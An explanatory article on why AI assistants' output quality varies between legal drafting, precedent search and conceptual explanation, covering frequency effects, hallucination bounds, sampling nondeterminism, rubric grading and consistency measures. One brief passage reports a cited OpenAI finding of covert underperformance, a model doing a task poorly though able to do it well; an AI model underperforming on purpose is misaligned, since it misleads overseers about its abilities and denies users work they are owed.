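# Why the quality of AI output varies by task, and what the variation says about reliability

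## What it means for output quality to vary

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns to predict how a passage continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them for contracts, computer code, travel plans and much else. An assistant may do one kind of work well and another badly, and it may also answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. These two problems have different remedies. Law is a convenient field for studying both, because lawyers ask for several distinct kinds of work and have professional standards for judging each.

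### One assistant, three jobs

Suppose a law firm gives one AI assistant three jobs, one each in drafting, precedent search and conceptual explanation. These are different task families, meaning groups of tasks that require the same kind of work.

The drafting job is for a client who is buying software and wants the supplier to pay if an outsider sues over it. The lawyer needs an indemnity clause, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. A serviceable draft might read: "Supplier shall indemnify Customer against all losses, including reasonable legal fees, arising from any third-party claim that the Software infringes intellectual property rights." A reader can tell who pays, and for what. A bad draft might read: "The parties shall indemnify each other for any issues relating to the Software." This commits the client to a promise it never meant to make, and doesn't define "issues".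 A bad draft can also be much harder to spot. If the serviceable clause ended with "to the extent caused by Supplier's wilful misconduct", it would still look professional, but the client would pay whenever the supplier infringed by accident.

Precedent search means finding the earlier court decisions and other authorities that bear on a legal question. According to *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on legal research, the researcher has to find the controlling authority (the one a court must follow), check that it is still good law and reconcile it with any conflicting statutes or cases. An answer that seems plausible can be wrong because of one outdated citation.

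For thirty years, US courts applied the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* when someone challenged an abortion restriction under the federal Constitution. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and courts now apply the far more lenient "rational basis" review. If asked which test applies, a good answer gives the new test and cites *Dobbs*. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a bad answer from a commercial research tool of that time. The tool gave the undue burden standard as current law and linked to a real case that described *Casey* and had not itself been overturned. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed the error.

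An answer of this kind can therefore go wrong in two ways, which Magesh and colleagues distinguish. The statement of law may be false, or it may be true but unsupported by the cited source. For example, an answer might correctly say that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

*Legal Research Bench* (Vals AI, 2026), the public results page of the same test, includes a sample question that illustrates the explanation job. A Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys them and leases them to the haulier for sixty months. After four months the compressors fail, and the manufacturer then goes bankrupt. Can the haulier stop paying rent?

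The haulier cannot stop paying, and a good explanation shows why. The finance company paid for the trailers but did not choose or make them, an arrangement Virginia's commercial code calls a finance lease. Once a business has accepted goods under such a lease, it must pay the rent whatever happens to them, which lawyers call a "hell or high water" obligation. It takes its complaints to the manufacturer, whose warranty passes through to it. A bad explanation might reason from everyday rentals, where a customer with a broken-down car expects to stop paying, and so lead the haulier to default. A less serious failure is to state the rule, repeat the facts and give the right outcome without connecting them. For this reason, in the grading that *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes, a law-trained reader marks such explanations for analysis as well as correctness.

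### How the assistant produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. After the words "Supplier shall", for example, a model might give "indemnify" a hypothetical probability of 70 percent and "defend" 20 percent. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities from the longer text. Two runs that pick different tokens early on can therefore produce different clauses. A draft that opens with "defend" will probably go on to say who runs the lawsuit, which a draft that opens with "indemnify" may never mention.

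Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical questions should get identical answers, but in practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining differences mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. This shifts the tokens' probabilities very slightly, which can change the software's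 choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Every later token in the answer depends on that choice.

Most legal products add retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to draw on when it answers, so it doesn't rely on its training alone. Magesh and colleagues compare answering without retrieval to a closed-book exam and answering with it to an open-book exam. If someone asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a retrieval system looks up the case in a database and passes the record to the model along with the question. Retrieval helps most with obscure cases, because the training text may have contained little or nothing about them.

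An AI tool that looks up sources can still retrieve the wrong one. Magesh and colleagues asked one tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, by a different judge, probably because its search matched the similar name.

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. The scaffold that Drozdov and colleagues built has five tools: a web search, a search of court decisions, a page reader, a way to query the documents collected so far, and a command that submits the final answer. The model outputs a search request, the scaffold runs the search and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model submits. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and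 the scaffold together. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in quality, and a test of one is only weak evidence about the other.

### How graders judge open-ended work

A program can check some kinds of output. If a model writes code, a tester can run it and see whether it works. No such check exists for an indemnity clause. Court results are no substitute, since *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strong brief may lose on bad facts and a weak one may win because the law favored its side.

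The usual solution is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. For the software clause, the criteria might be that the supplier is the party that pays, that the promise covers legal fees, and that the draft doesn't put a matching duty on the client. Yang and colleagues use a separate rubric for each task, written by legal experts. Answers gain points for structure, style and substance and lose points for invented or irrelevant material. Different families of tasks need different criteria, so *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, has separate rubrics for consultations, case analysis and document drafting, with an average of 23 items for each drafting task.

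Other rubrics include only requirements. Each item in *Legal Research Bench* is a yes-or-no question about something a correct answer must contain, and an answer has to satisfy all of them. Vals AI justifies this strictness by arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may read as sound while leaving out a critical point. The clause with "wilful misconduct" at the end would be an example, since it could pass all three criteria in the previous paragraph and still fail the client.

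That example also shows the main weakness of rubrics, which test only what their authors thought to include. Yang and colleagues mention persuasive force and strategic judgment as qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to list in advance. An alternative is to ask a lawyer which of two answers is better. This can pick up qualities that no one wrote down, but a preference alone gives little information about what was wrong with the rejected answer.

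Lawyers' time is expensive, so much of the grading is now done by model judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. Anthropic notes that model judges are flexible and scale well, but that they can give the same answer different grades and need to be calibrated against human experts. To choose a judge, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate model judges mark the same set of answers item by item, then compared the marks. Because a model judge can grade the same answer differently each time, a change in score between runs may come from a change in the answer or only from the grading.

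### Three kinds of variation

People who say that AI is "hit and miss" may have any of three things in mind.

One kind of variation is between task families. An assistant helping to plan a wedding writes a charming toast, then produces a seating plan that leaves out two guests. In the law firm, an assistant drafts clauses well but cites overruled cases. Experience with people is a poor guide to where these weak spots are. A person who can explain a doctrine elegantly can usually also say whether the leading case still stands, so it is natural to assume the same of a machine.

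The common word for such a profile is "jagged". O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word to a 2023 paper on a trial with consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier". The other popular term, "jagged intelligence", came from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in July 2024. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), proposes defining jaggedness as departure from the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. People's abilities are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

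Quality also varies within a family of tasks, between tasks that look alike or between two wordings of one task. An assistant might state a tenant's notice period correctly for one state and wrongly for a neighbouring state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of rewording, in which a customer types "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rewording is the cleaner test, because similar tasks may differ in difficulty, whereas a customer who rephrases a request has every reason to expect the same treatment.

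The third kind is run-to-run variation, where the same system gives different results for the same input. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. The airline would then be giving different answers to customers in identical circumstances, and would face complaints and legal exposure as a result.

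People can easily mistake one kind of variation for another. A lawyer who gets a poor answer, rephrases the question and gets a good one will tend to credit the new wording, even though the old wording might have worked on a second try. Separating the effect of wording from the effect of chance requires running each wording several times.

Not every difference between outputs is a difference in quality. Five runs of the drafting job will probably produce five differently worded clauses, and all five may protect the client. Some tasks even call for variety. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful.

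### Stable and erratic performance

Performance on a task is stable if repeated runs consistently succeed or consistently fail, and erratic if the outcome changes from run to run. Performance can be stable even when the answers are worded differently, because only success or failure counts.

Output can be stable without being correct, as when an assistant wrongly names *Casey* as current law on every one of twenty runs. Asking again is a natural way to check an answer, but getting the same answer shows only that the model tends to produce it. Repeating the question can expose an error that appears on some runs, but if the error appears every time, someone has to look up the case to find it.

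Even so, a stable failure is often easier to manage. Once a firm knows that its assistant gets a certain kind of question wrong, the firm can send those questions to a person and tell whether a new version has fixed the fault. If the failure is erratic, the assistant may answer a question correctly in a trial and later get the same question wrong in front of a client.

### What an average leaves out

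A test result is usually one figure, the share of tasks on which a system succeeded. Suppose three imaginary assistants are each tested on the same number of tasks from each family.

| | Drafting | Precedent search | Explanation | Five runs of the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 30% | 60% | All succeed or all fail |
| Assistant B | 60% | 60% | 60% | All succeed or all fail |
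| Assistant C | 60% | 60% | 60% | Three succeed, two fail |

All three average 60 percent, but a firm should treat them differently. It could use A for drafting but not for work involving precedents. Within each family, B always completes the same six tasks in ten and fails the other four, so the firm would want to find out what those four have in common. C can do every task on the list, but nobody knows whether it has succeeded on a given attempt, so a person must check all of its work.

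Breaking the average down by family is enough to pick out A, but not to separate B from C. If the testers ran each task once, as many tests do, both would succeed on about six tasks in ten in every family. To tell them apart, the testers would have to run the tasks again and see that B failed the same ones while C failed a different set. Even repeated runs wouldn't reveal how sensitive any of the three assistants was to wording unless someone also rephrased the questions.

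## Theory: why some tasks come out better than others

In the table above, assistant A drafts well and searches badly, while assistant C may succeed or fail at any task. Researchers have proposed several causes for such patterns, some in the text a model learned from, some in its later training and some in the task itself. One cause may help drafting while another hurts it.

### Common text and rare text

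A model that learns by predicting text gets far more practice on common passages than on rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that this should affect accuracy even on tasks where a fixed procedure gives the answer and probability ought not to matter. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The decoding procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but shifts of one, three and thirteen are much more common online than the rest. A shift of one is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used three, and forums use thirteen to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of one and 76 percent with a shift of three, but only 2 percent with a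 shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three could also decode a shift of two.

Accuracy depended on the message as well as the cipher. With a shift of thirteen, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences but 13 percent of improbable, scrambled ones. Its mistakes were often fluent. With a shift of twelve, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

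McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to how well the output fits the input, multiplied by how common the output is in general. If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, only one output fits, so how common it is doesn't matter. If the model is unsure, how common each output is can decide which one it favors. For example, if the right answer fits three times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as common, the wrong answer is about three times as probable.

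The sorting tests help check whether rare tasks might come out worse only because they are harder. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32 percent. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as the reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and accuracy was 82 and 80 percent, so the difficulty with words was evidently not in reversing the order.

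Those scores are now out of date, and the pattern had already weakened a year later. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76 percent of the time and from the second letters 3 percent of the time, while o1 scored 100 and 99.9 percent. On the cipher, however, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. The gap between sorting words in alphabetical and reverse order also reappeared when every word on the list began with "i", which made sorting harder. A model may therefore look insensitive to frequency only because the test is too easy for it.

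Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the effect of frequency more directly by choosing how often each task appeared in the training data. They mixed invented tasks into ordinary text and used it to train a series of models called OLMo, which ranged from 4 million to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks.

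Huang and colleagues explain the difference as competition for space. The simplified network they analyse has room for a limited number of features, and training keeps those with the highest utility, meaning the frequency of the task multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. Suppose a common task makes up 92 percent of the training and a rare one 8 percent, and that in each task the first feature is worth 1, the second a quarter and the third a ninth. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10, and the rare task's best feature has 0.08. A network with room for three features keeps only those for the common task, and needs room for a fourth before it keeps any for the rare one. When the researchers withheld the rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, small networks learned it briefly and then lost it as updates for common tasks resumed. Large networks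 retained more of it.

Frequency can also lose influence as training goes on. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on 18 kinds of question that compare two named things. At the earliest checkpoint, how often a name appears in the training text was the dominant influence in 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine kinds that ask for the smaller of the two things, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Other influences largely took over later.

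For legal work, this predicts good results on standard clauses and leading doctrines, which appear often in print, and worse results when a client wants something unusual. For example, if the client wants the supplier to cover even losses that the client's own carelessness made worse, a model may still add the customary exclusion because so many published clauses contain it. Frequency may also favour old law. Legal writing treated *Casey* as current for thirty years and has treated *Dobbs* that way for only a few, so a model that relies on its training may apply the overruled test. That is an inference, and the research tool that made this mistake also retrieved documents, a step that could have failed for other reasons.

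### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can sometimes work out a fact it has never seen. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the example that 2.345754 is smaller than 8.754, which follows from a rule. No rule gives the publication year of *The Shining* or the volume and page number of a court decision, so a model must have seen them somewhere.

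*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained only to predict text must get some arbitrary facts wrong, even if every sentence in its training text was true. These plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. The minimum error rate depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text.

The share of statements whose facts appear only once in the training text estimates how many new statements will concern facts that the text doesn't contain. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining text doesn't give that birthday. The next new statement is in much the same position as the one removed, so about a fifth of new birthday statements should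 concern birthdays that the training text doesn't contain. Prediction training pushes the model to match the frequencies of real text, so it also produces statements about these people, for each of whom only one of 365 possible dates is right.

The bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. If s is 20 percent, W is 364 (the number of wrong dates), N is 100 million and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 18 percent. Country capitals, by contrast, all appear repeatedly in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

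Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item based on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, false output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. It did not reach 100 percent partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound. Hallucination also rose with this share in small language models trained on invented biographies. In one of these models, repeating 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40 percent. The repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had learned, so it produced statements it hadn't learned less often.

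In law, the bound applies to obscure authorities. If only one document in the training text mentions a county court's ruling, a model without retrieval has little basis for stating the ruling's date, its judge or what it decided. The bound doesn't cover much-cited decisions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala on which the bound builds, exempts facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. The theory therefore can't explain every invented citation.

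It also assumes that the right answer is no more likely than any wrong one, but much legal information follows at least a partial pattern. A model that has never seen a small state's notice period for tenants would do better to guess thirty days than eleven. Uzunoglu and colleagues build their theory on intermediate cases, where the truth of an unseen statement is neither settled nor random. If half of the plausible candidates are true, a model that guesses among them should produce one true new statement for every false one. In experiments on materials science and genetics, they found that training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct new answers. Explaining how a doctrine applies to novel facts may be similar, since the extrapolation that produces good arguments also produces bad ones.

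None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers train models further after the prediction stage, partly to reduce false answers, but the usual tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, even a guess that is only 10 percent likely to be right scores better on average than "I don't know". If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose about eight points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90 percent confident.

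In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models of late 2025 about such penalties before asking them 4,326 short factual questions. At penalties of three and nine points, all four finished below zero, so they would have scored better by declining every question. This is a serious weakness for precedent search, since a lawyer would much rather hear that the search found nothing than receive a confident guess.

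### Work that a program can check

After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and training makes output like the highly rated attempts more probable. A program can score an enormous number of attempts, for example by running code that the model has written. Lawyers scoring indemnity clauses can't read that many. A developer can use a model to judge the clauses instead, but training will then reward any output that the judge wrongly rates highly.

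This suggests that models should be strongest where answers are easy to check. OpenAI's o1 fits this pattern. It was trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and improved greatly on puzzles with definite answers. The mathematical results that Uzunoglu and colleagues mention also fit, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. But mathematics and code also attract a lot of data and effort, so we can't tell from these successes how much checkable rewards contributed.

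*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers a more general theory. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each step may help some capabilities more than others. Shu and Wei assign each capability a share of the step based on how strongly the step affects it. The shares add up to one and the total amount of training is finite, so a larger share for one capability leaves less for the rest. For example, if training has 100 units to distribute and coding receives 70 instead of 50, the other capabilities divide 30 units instead of 50.

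The theorem shows that greater improvement in coding lowers the average improvement that the theory can guarantee for other capabilities. Their actual improvement may be higher, so better coding doesn't have to mean worse drafting. Shu and Wei also allow for capabilities that share structure. If practice with nested conditions in code helps a model handle nested exceptions in a contract, training on code benefits both. The result also depends on how one divides ability into separate capabilities, and they say there is no single correct way to do this.

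Their paper contains no experiments and doesn't discuss reinforcement learning, so the connection to checkable rewards is an extension of their argument. The extension is reasonable because a reward determines which changes training makes. The closest experimental support comes from Huang and colleagues, whose networks learned some tasks at the expense of others, though the cause there was task frequency and limited space.

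A program can check part of each of the three legal jobs. It can confirm that a cited case exists and that a quotation matches its source, but it will struggle to determine whether the case is controlling. In the trailer dispute, it could check the conclusion that the haulier must keep paying, but a model could reach that conclusion through poor reasoning. In a contract, a program can find an undefined term more easily than a bad bargain. If checkable rewards matter as much as people suppose, real citations, correct conclusions and tidy documents should improve sooner than legal judgment.

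### One right answer or many

Other things being equal, a model that is slightly off target is more likely to produce something acceptable when it drafts a clause than when it identifies which case controls. Thousands of differently worded clauses could protect the software client, but the question of which case controls may have only one right answer.

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper contains a more general bound that bears on this, although they don't apply it to drafting. It starts from an easier job, telling valid answers from errors, and shows that a model which is bad at that job must also produce errors:

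error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Let V be the number of valid answers and E the number of erroneous ones. Suppose a well-calibrated model would misclassify 30 percent of the answers in a balanced test. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 erroneous ones. V/E is then about half a percent, and the model must be wrong at least 59 percent of the time. If there were half as many valid answers as erroneous ones, that minimum would fall to 10 percent, and with slightly more valid answers it would fall to zero.

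A low minimum does not guarantee quality, however. A clause can go wrong in thousands of ways too, and nobody can count the good and bad versions the way they can count dates. Some of drafting's apparent advantage may also come from lenient or inattentive grading. Anyone can look up a false citation, but a grader can miss "to the extent caused by Supplier's wilful misconduct" in a polished clause. To find out how much of the advantage comes from grading, graders would need to apply equally strict requirements to both kinds of work.

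### Chains of steps

Searching for legal precedent takes a sequence of steps, from identifying the legal issue to checking that a case is still good law. If a task has ten required steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). To reach 90 percent overall, each step would have to succeed about 99 percent of the time.

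This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but they may fail together, for example because the system misunderstood the question at the start. The task would succeed 95 percent of the time if all ten steps always succeeded or failed together, and only 50 percent of the time if no attempt ever had more than one failed step. Systems can also correct their own errors. If a system fixed half of them, each step would succeed 97.5 percent of the time, and the whole task would succeed 78 percent of the time if the steps were independent.

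The chance of an error-free result depends on how many steps have to be right, so drafting tasks don't always come out better. An awkward sentence in a short letter does little harm. But in a forty-clause agreement the definitions must match throughout, and if each clause has a 95 percent chance of being right, only about 13 percent of such agreements would be free of error. The explanation of the trailer lease has perhaps four essential steps, which at the same rate would all be right 81 percent of the time. Compounding can also make results erratic even when each step is nearly stable. Each of the ten search steps almost always works, but the complete search succeeds about three times in five, like assistant C.

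Some intermediate steps take place inside the network, where nobody sees them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a task designed to measure how well a network learns such a step. On each turn, the network sees a board with weights in five slots. A high total in slot one switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the next board, which the network has to predict. Adding up the weights is the lower layer of the task, and predicting the odds is the upper layer.

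Tsiokos trained small networks on the prediction alone, then tested which totals a simple classifier could read from their internal state. The classifier could read the slot-one total for 97 to 98 percent of boards. For the other four slots, which the prediction never requires, the figure was 5 to 10 percent, down from 24 to 37 percent before training. The networks had learned the lower layer mainly where the upper layer depended on it.

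The networks' average error was tiny, but they misplaced about 25 percentage points of probability on some specially built sequences. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misread boards had totals close to a cutoff between categories. In another comparison, which used three networks that also had to output the totals, the number of misread boards fell from 1,693 to 199 when Tsiokos fed those totals into the prediction. So imperfect learning of the lower layer and a poor connection between the layers caused some of the errors.

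Wrong totals didn't cause all the failures, because some networks failed even with perfect totals. Gaps in what a system has learned about, which are the basis of Gans's model of patchy knowledge, can't be the full explanation either, since some of the compared networks had identical training data. Retraining a model for a narrow purpose may also damage its other abilities. Tsiokos took three networks that computed the totals correctly for all 1,555 test sequences and gave them a single training update for the prediction alone. Afterwards, they computed the totals correctly for 393, 5 and 518 sequences.

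These networks had about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos leaves larger systems to future tests. If language models behave similarly, a model could state the finance lease rule perfectly and still misclassify a borderline lease, because the rule depends on classification, which is a lower layer.

### Missing documents and client context

Sometimes the model lacks information that training could not have supplied. If it wasn't given the earlier email in which the software client gave up its indemnity for a lower price, it can't take that concession into account. Nor can it find an unpublished ruling that isn't in its database. A skilled lawyer with the same papers would do no better unless they asked for more.

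Models often answer an ambiguous question without requesting clarification. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article describes three popular assistants' answers to "What does PGGB stand for?", given without any context. One answered with a statistical term, another with an investment fund and the third with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a question about where the abbreviation came from. The scoring problem described earlier applies here too, because most tests give a request for clarification no more credit than a wrong answer.

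Drafting suffers most from missing client context, and precedent search suffers most from missing documents. Explaining a general concept needs little of either unless someone asks how it applies to their own case. Missing context therefore counteracts the advantage that drafting gets from having many acceptable answers. A test that supplies all the necessary facts may not reveal this problem, so a system could draft well in the test and badly in a real office.

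A model that has the ability and information to do a task well can still do it poorly because it is unwilling. OpenAI reported this about one of its own models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### Why repeated runs differ

Most of the causes above make some tasks harder than others, but variation between runs of the same task must come from something that changes between attempts. Usually this is sampling. At temperature zero, it is mainly server load, which changes the batch size and therefore how the calculations are rounded. Thinking Machines confirmed the role of server load by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, after which repeated runs gave identical output.

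At temperature zero, a model that gives *Dobbs* a 99 percent probability and *Casey* 1 percent will name *Dobbs* on every run. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the answer may depend on how many other people are using the server. A long answer contains more of these near-ties than a short one, so it is more likely to vary between runs. A research agent adds another source of variation, because a different search query can return different documents.

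How much a model's answers vary between runs should depend on why the task is difficult. If a model has not learned an arbitrary fact, its probability is spread over many candidates, and repeated runs should give different wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. If the training text leads a model to put most of its probability on one wrong answer, repeated runs are more likely to give the same mistake. Applying the overruled *Casey* test could be a mistake of that kind.

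Developers can use disagreement between runs to filter answers. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models answer every question twice and withhold its answer if the two responses conflicted. This reduced the number of wrong answers from every model but also removed some correct ones.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

Huang and colleagues demonstrated that frequency affects what models learn by deliberately varying it. The bound for facts seen only once has been proved and is supported by experiments on small models, but only for arbitrary facts and for models without further training. The effect of batching has also been demonstrated. Missing information can clearly spoil an answer, but how often it does so in legal practice is an open question.

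The formula for compounding errors is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, and how far that holds for real errors is uncertain. Tsiokos demonstrated the effect of an imperfectly learned lower layer in one artificial task. The claims that checkable rewards favour some work and that drafting benefits from having many acceptable answers are plausible, but the research described here doesn't test them. Shu and Wei's theory makes the claim about checkable rewards more precise but adds no evidence for it.

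None of these studies measured how much each cause contributes to the gap between drafting, precedent search and explanation. A firm can narrow down the causes for its own assistant by changing one thing at a time. If an answer about abortion law becomes correct once someone pastes *Dobbs* into the prompt, the assistant either lacked the case or failed to find it. If the answer is still wrong, better retrieval won't fix it.

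## How to measure spread as well as averages

Suppose a law firm tests two assistants on 100 explanation tasks, 100 drafting tasks and 100 precedent searches, and both succeed on 80 percent overall. One scores 80 percent on each type of task, while the other scores 98 percent on explanation, 90 percent on drafting and 52 percent on search. The firm needs a figure that distinguishes the two. It also needs to know whether the 52 percent means that the assistant consistently succeeds on about half of the searches or that it might fail on any of them.

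### Spread between task families

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The uneven assistant's scores differ from their average of 80 by 18, 10 and −28 points. Squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with zero for the even assistant.

Chance alone produces some spread. A system with a true success rate of 80 percent in every family will rarely score exactly 80 on all three sets of 100 tasks, and the standard deviation of its scores will typically be around 3 points. A standard deviation of 20 is far beyond that, but one of 4 would be a poor reason to stop using an assistant for search.

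An uneven assistant's average also depends on the mix of work. If search made up 60 percent of the firm's tasks and the other two families 20 percent each, the uneven assistant would succeed only 69 percent of the time, while the even one would still succeed 80 percent. The standard deviation doesn't show which family is weak, so a useful test report also gives the score for each family.

### Three ways to score 52 percent

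The 52 percent on search could be completely stable, with 52 of the 100 tasks succeeding on every run and the other 48 always failing. It could also be completely erratic, with every task succeeding 52 percent of the time. Or it could be a mixture, such as half of the tasks succeeding 90 percent of the time and the other half 14 percent.

Two measures based on repeated attempts separate these cases. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If results are stable, both measures stay at 52 percent however many attempts are made. If results are erratic, four attempts all succeed only 7 percent of the time (0.52^4), but at least one succeeds 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.48^4).

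| Search results | One attempt | pass^4 | pass@4 | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 52% | 52% | 52% | 0.2496 | 0 |
| Mixed | 52% | 33% | 73% | 0.1444 | 0.1052 |
| Erratic | 52% | 7% | 95% | 0 | 0.2496 |

The last two columns use variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and a share p of all attempts succeed, the variance is p(1 − p). Here that is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.2496, in every row. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

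total variance = variance of the tasks' success rates + average variance within a task

In the stable case, every task has a success rate of 0 or 1, so results don't vary within a task and the total variance of 0.2496 lies between tasks. In the erratic case, every task has the same success rate, so all the variance lies within tasks. In the mixed case, each task's success rate is 0.38 above or below the average, so the variance between tasks is 0.38², or 0.1444, and the remaining 0.1052 lies within tasks.

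The same law applies to the uneven assistant as a whole. Its total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Differences between families account for 0.04, only a quarter of the total, even with a gap of 46 points between explanation and search. Variation within the search family contributes another 0.083, and the three family scores don't show whether that part is stable or erratic.

Lowering the temperature can move variance from within questions to between them without improving the answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and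 the total doesn't change.

Measurements on real models show a similar shift. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a coding test. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in the comparisons came from differences between answers to the same question, but at 0.2 most of it came from differences between questions. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

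### Estimating consistency from repeated runs

A tester doesn't know a task's true success rate and has to estimate it. If the tester runs a task n times and it succeeds c times, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The pass^k estimate is therefore the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the pass@k estimate is the share that contain at least one success. Suppose an assistant completes a task on three runs out of five. Of the ten pairs those five runs form, three contain two successes, so the pass^2 estimate is 30 percent. One pair contains two failures, so the pass@2 estimate is 90 percent. Squaring the 60 percent success rate would give 36 percent for pass^2, but that method overestimates on average because it counts pairs that match a successful run with itself.

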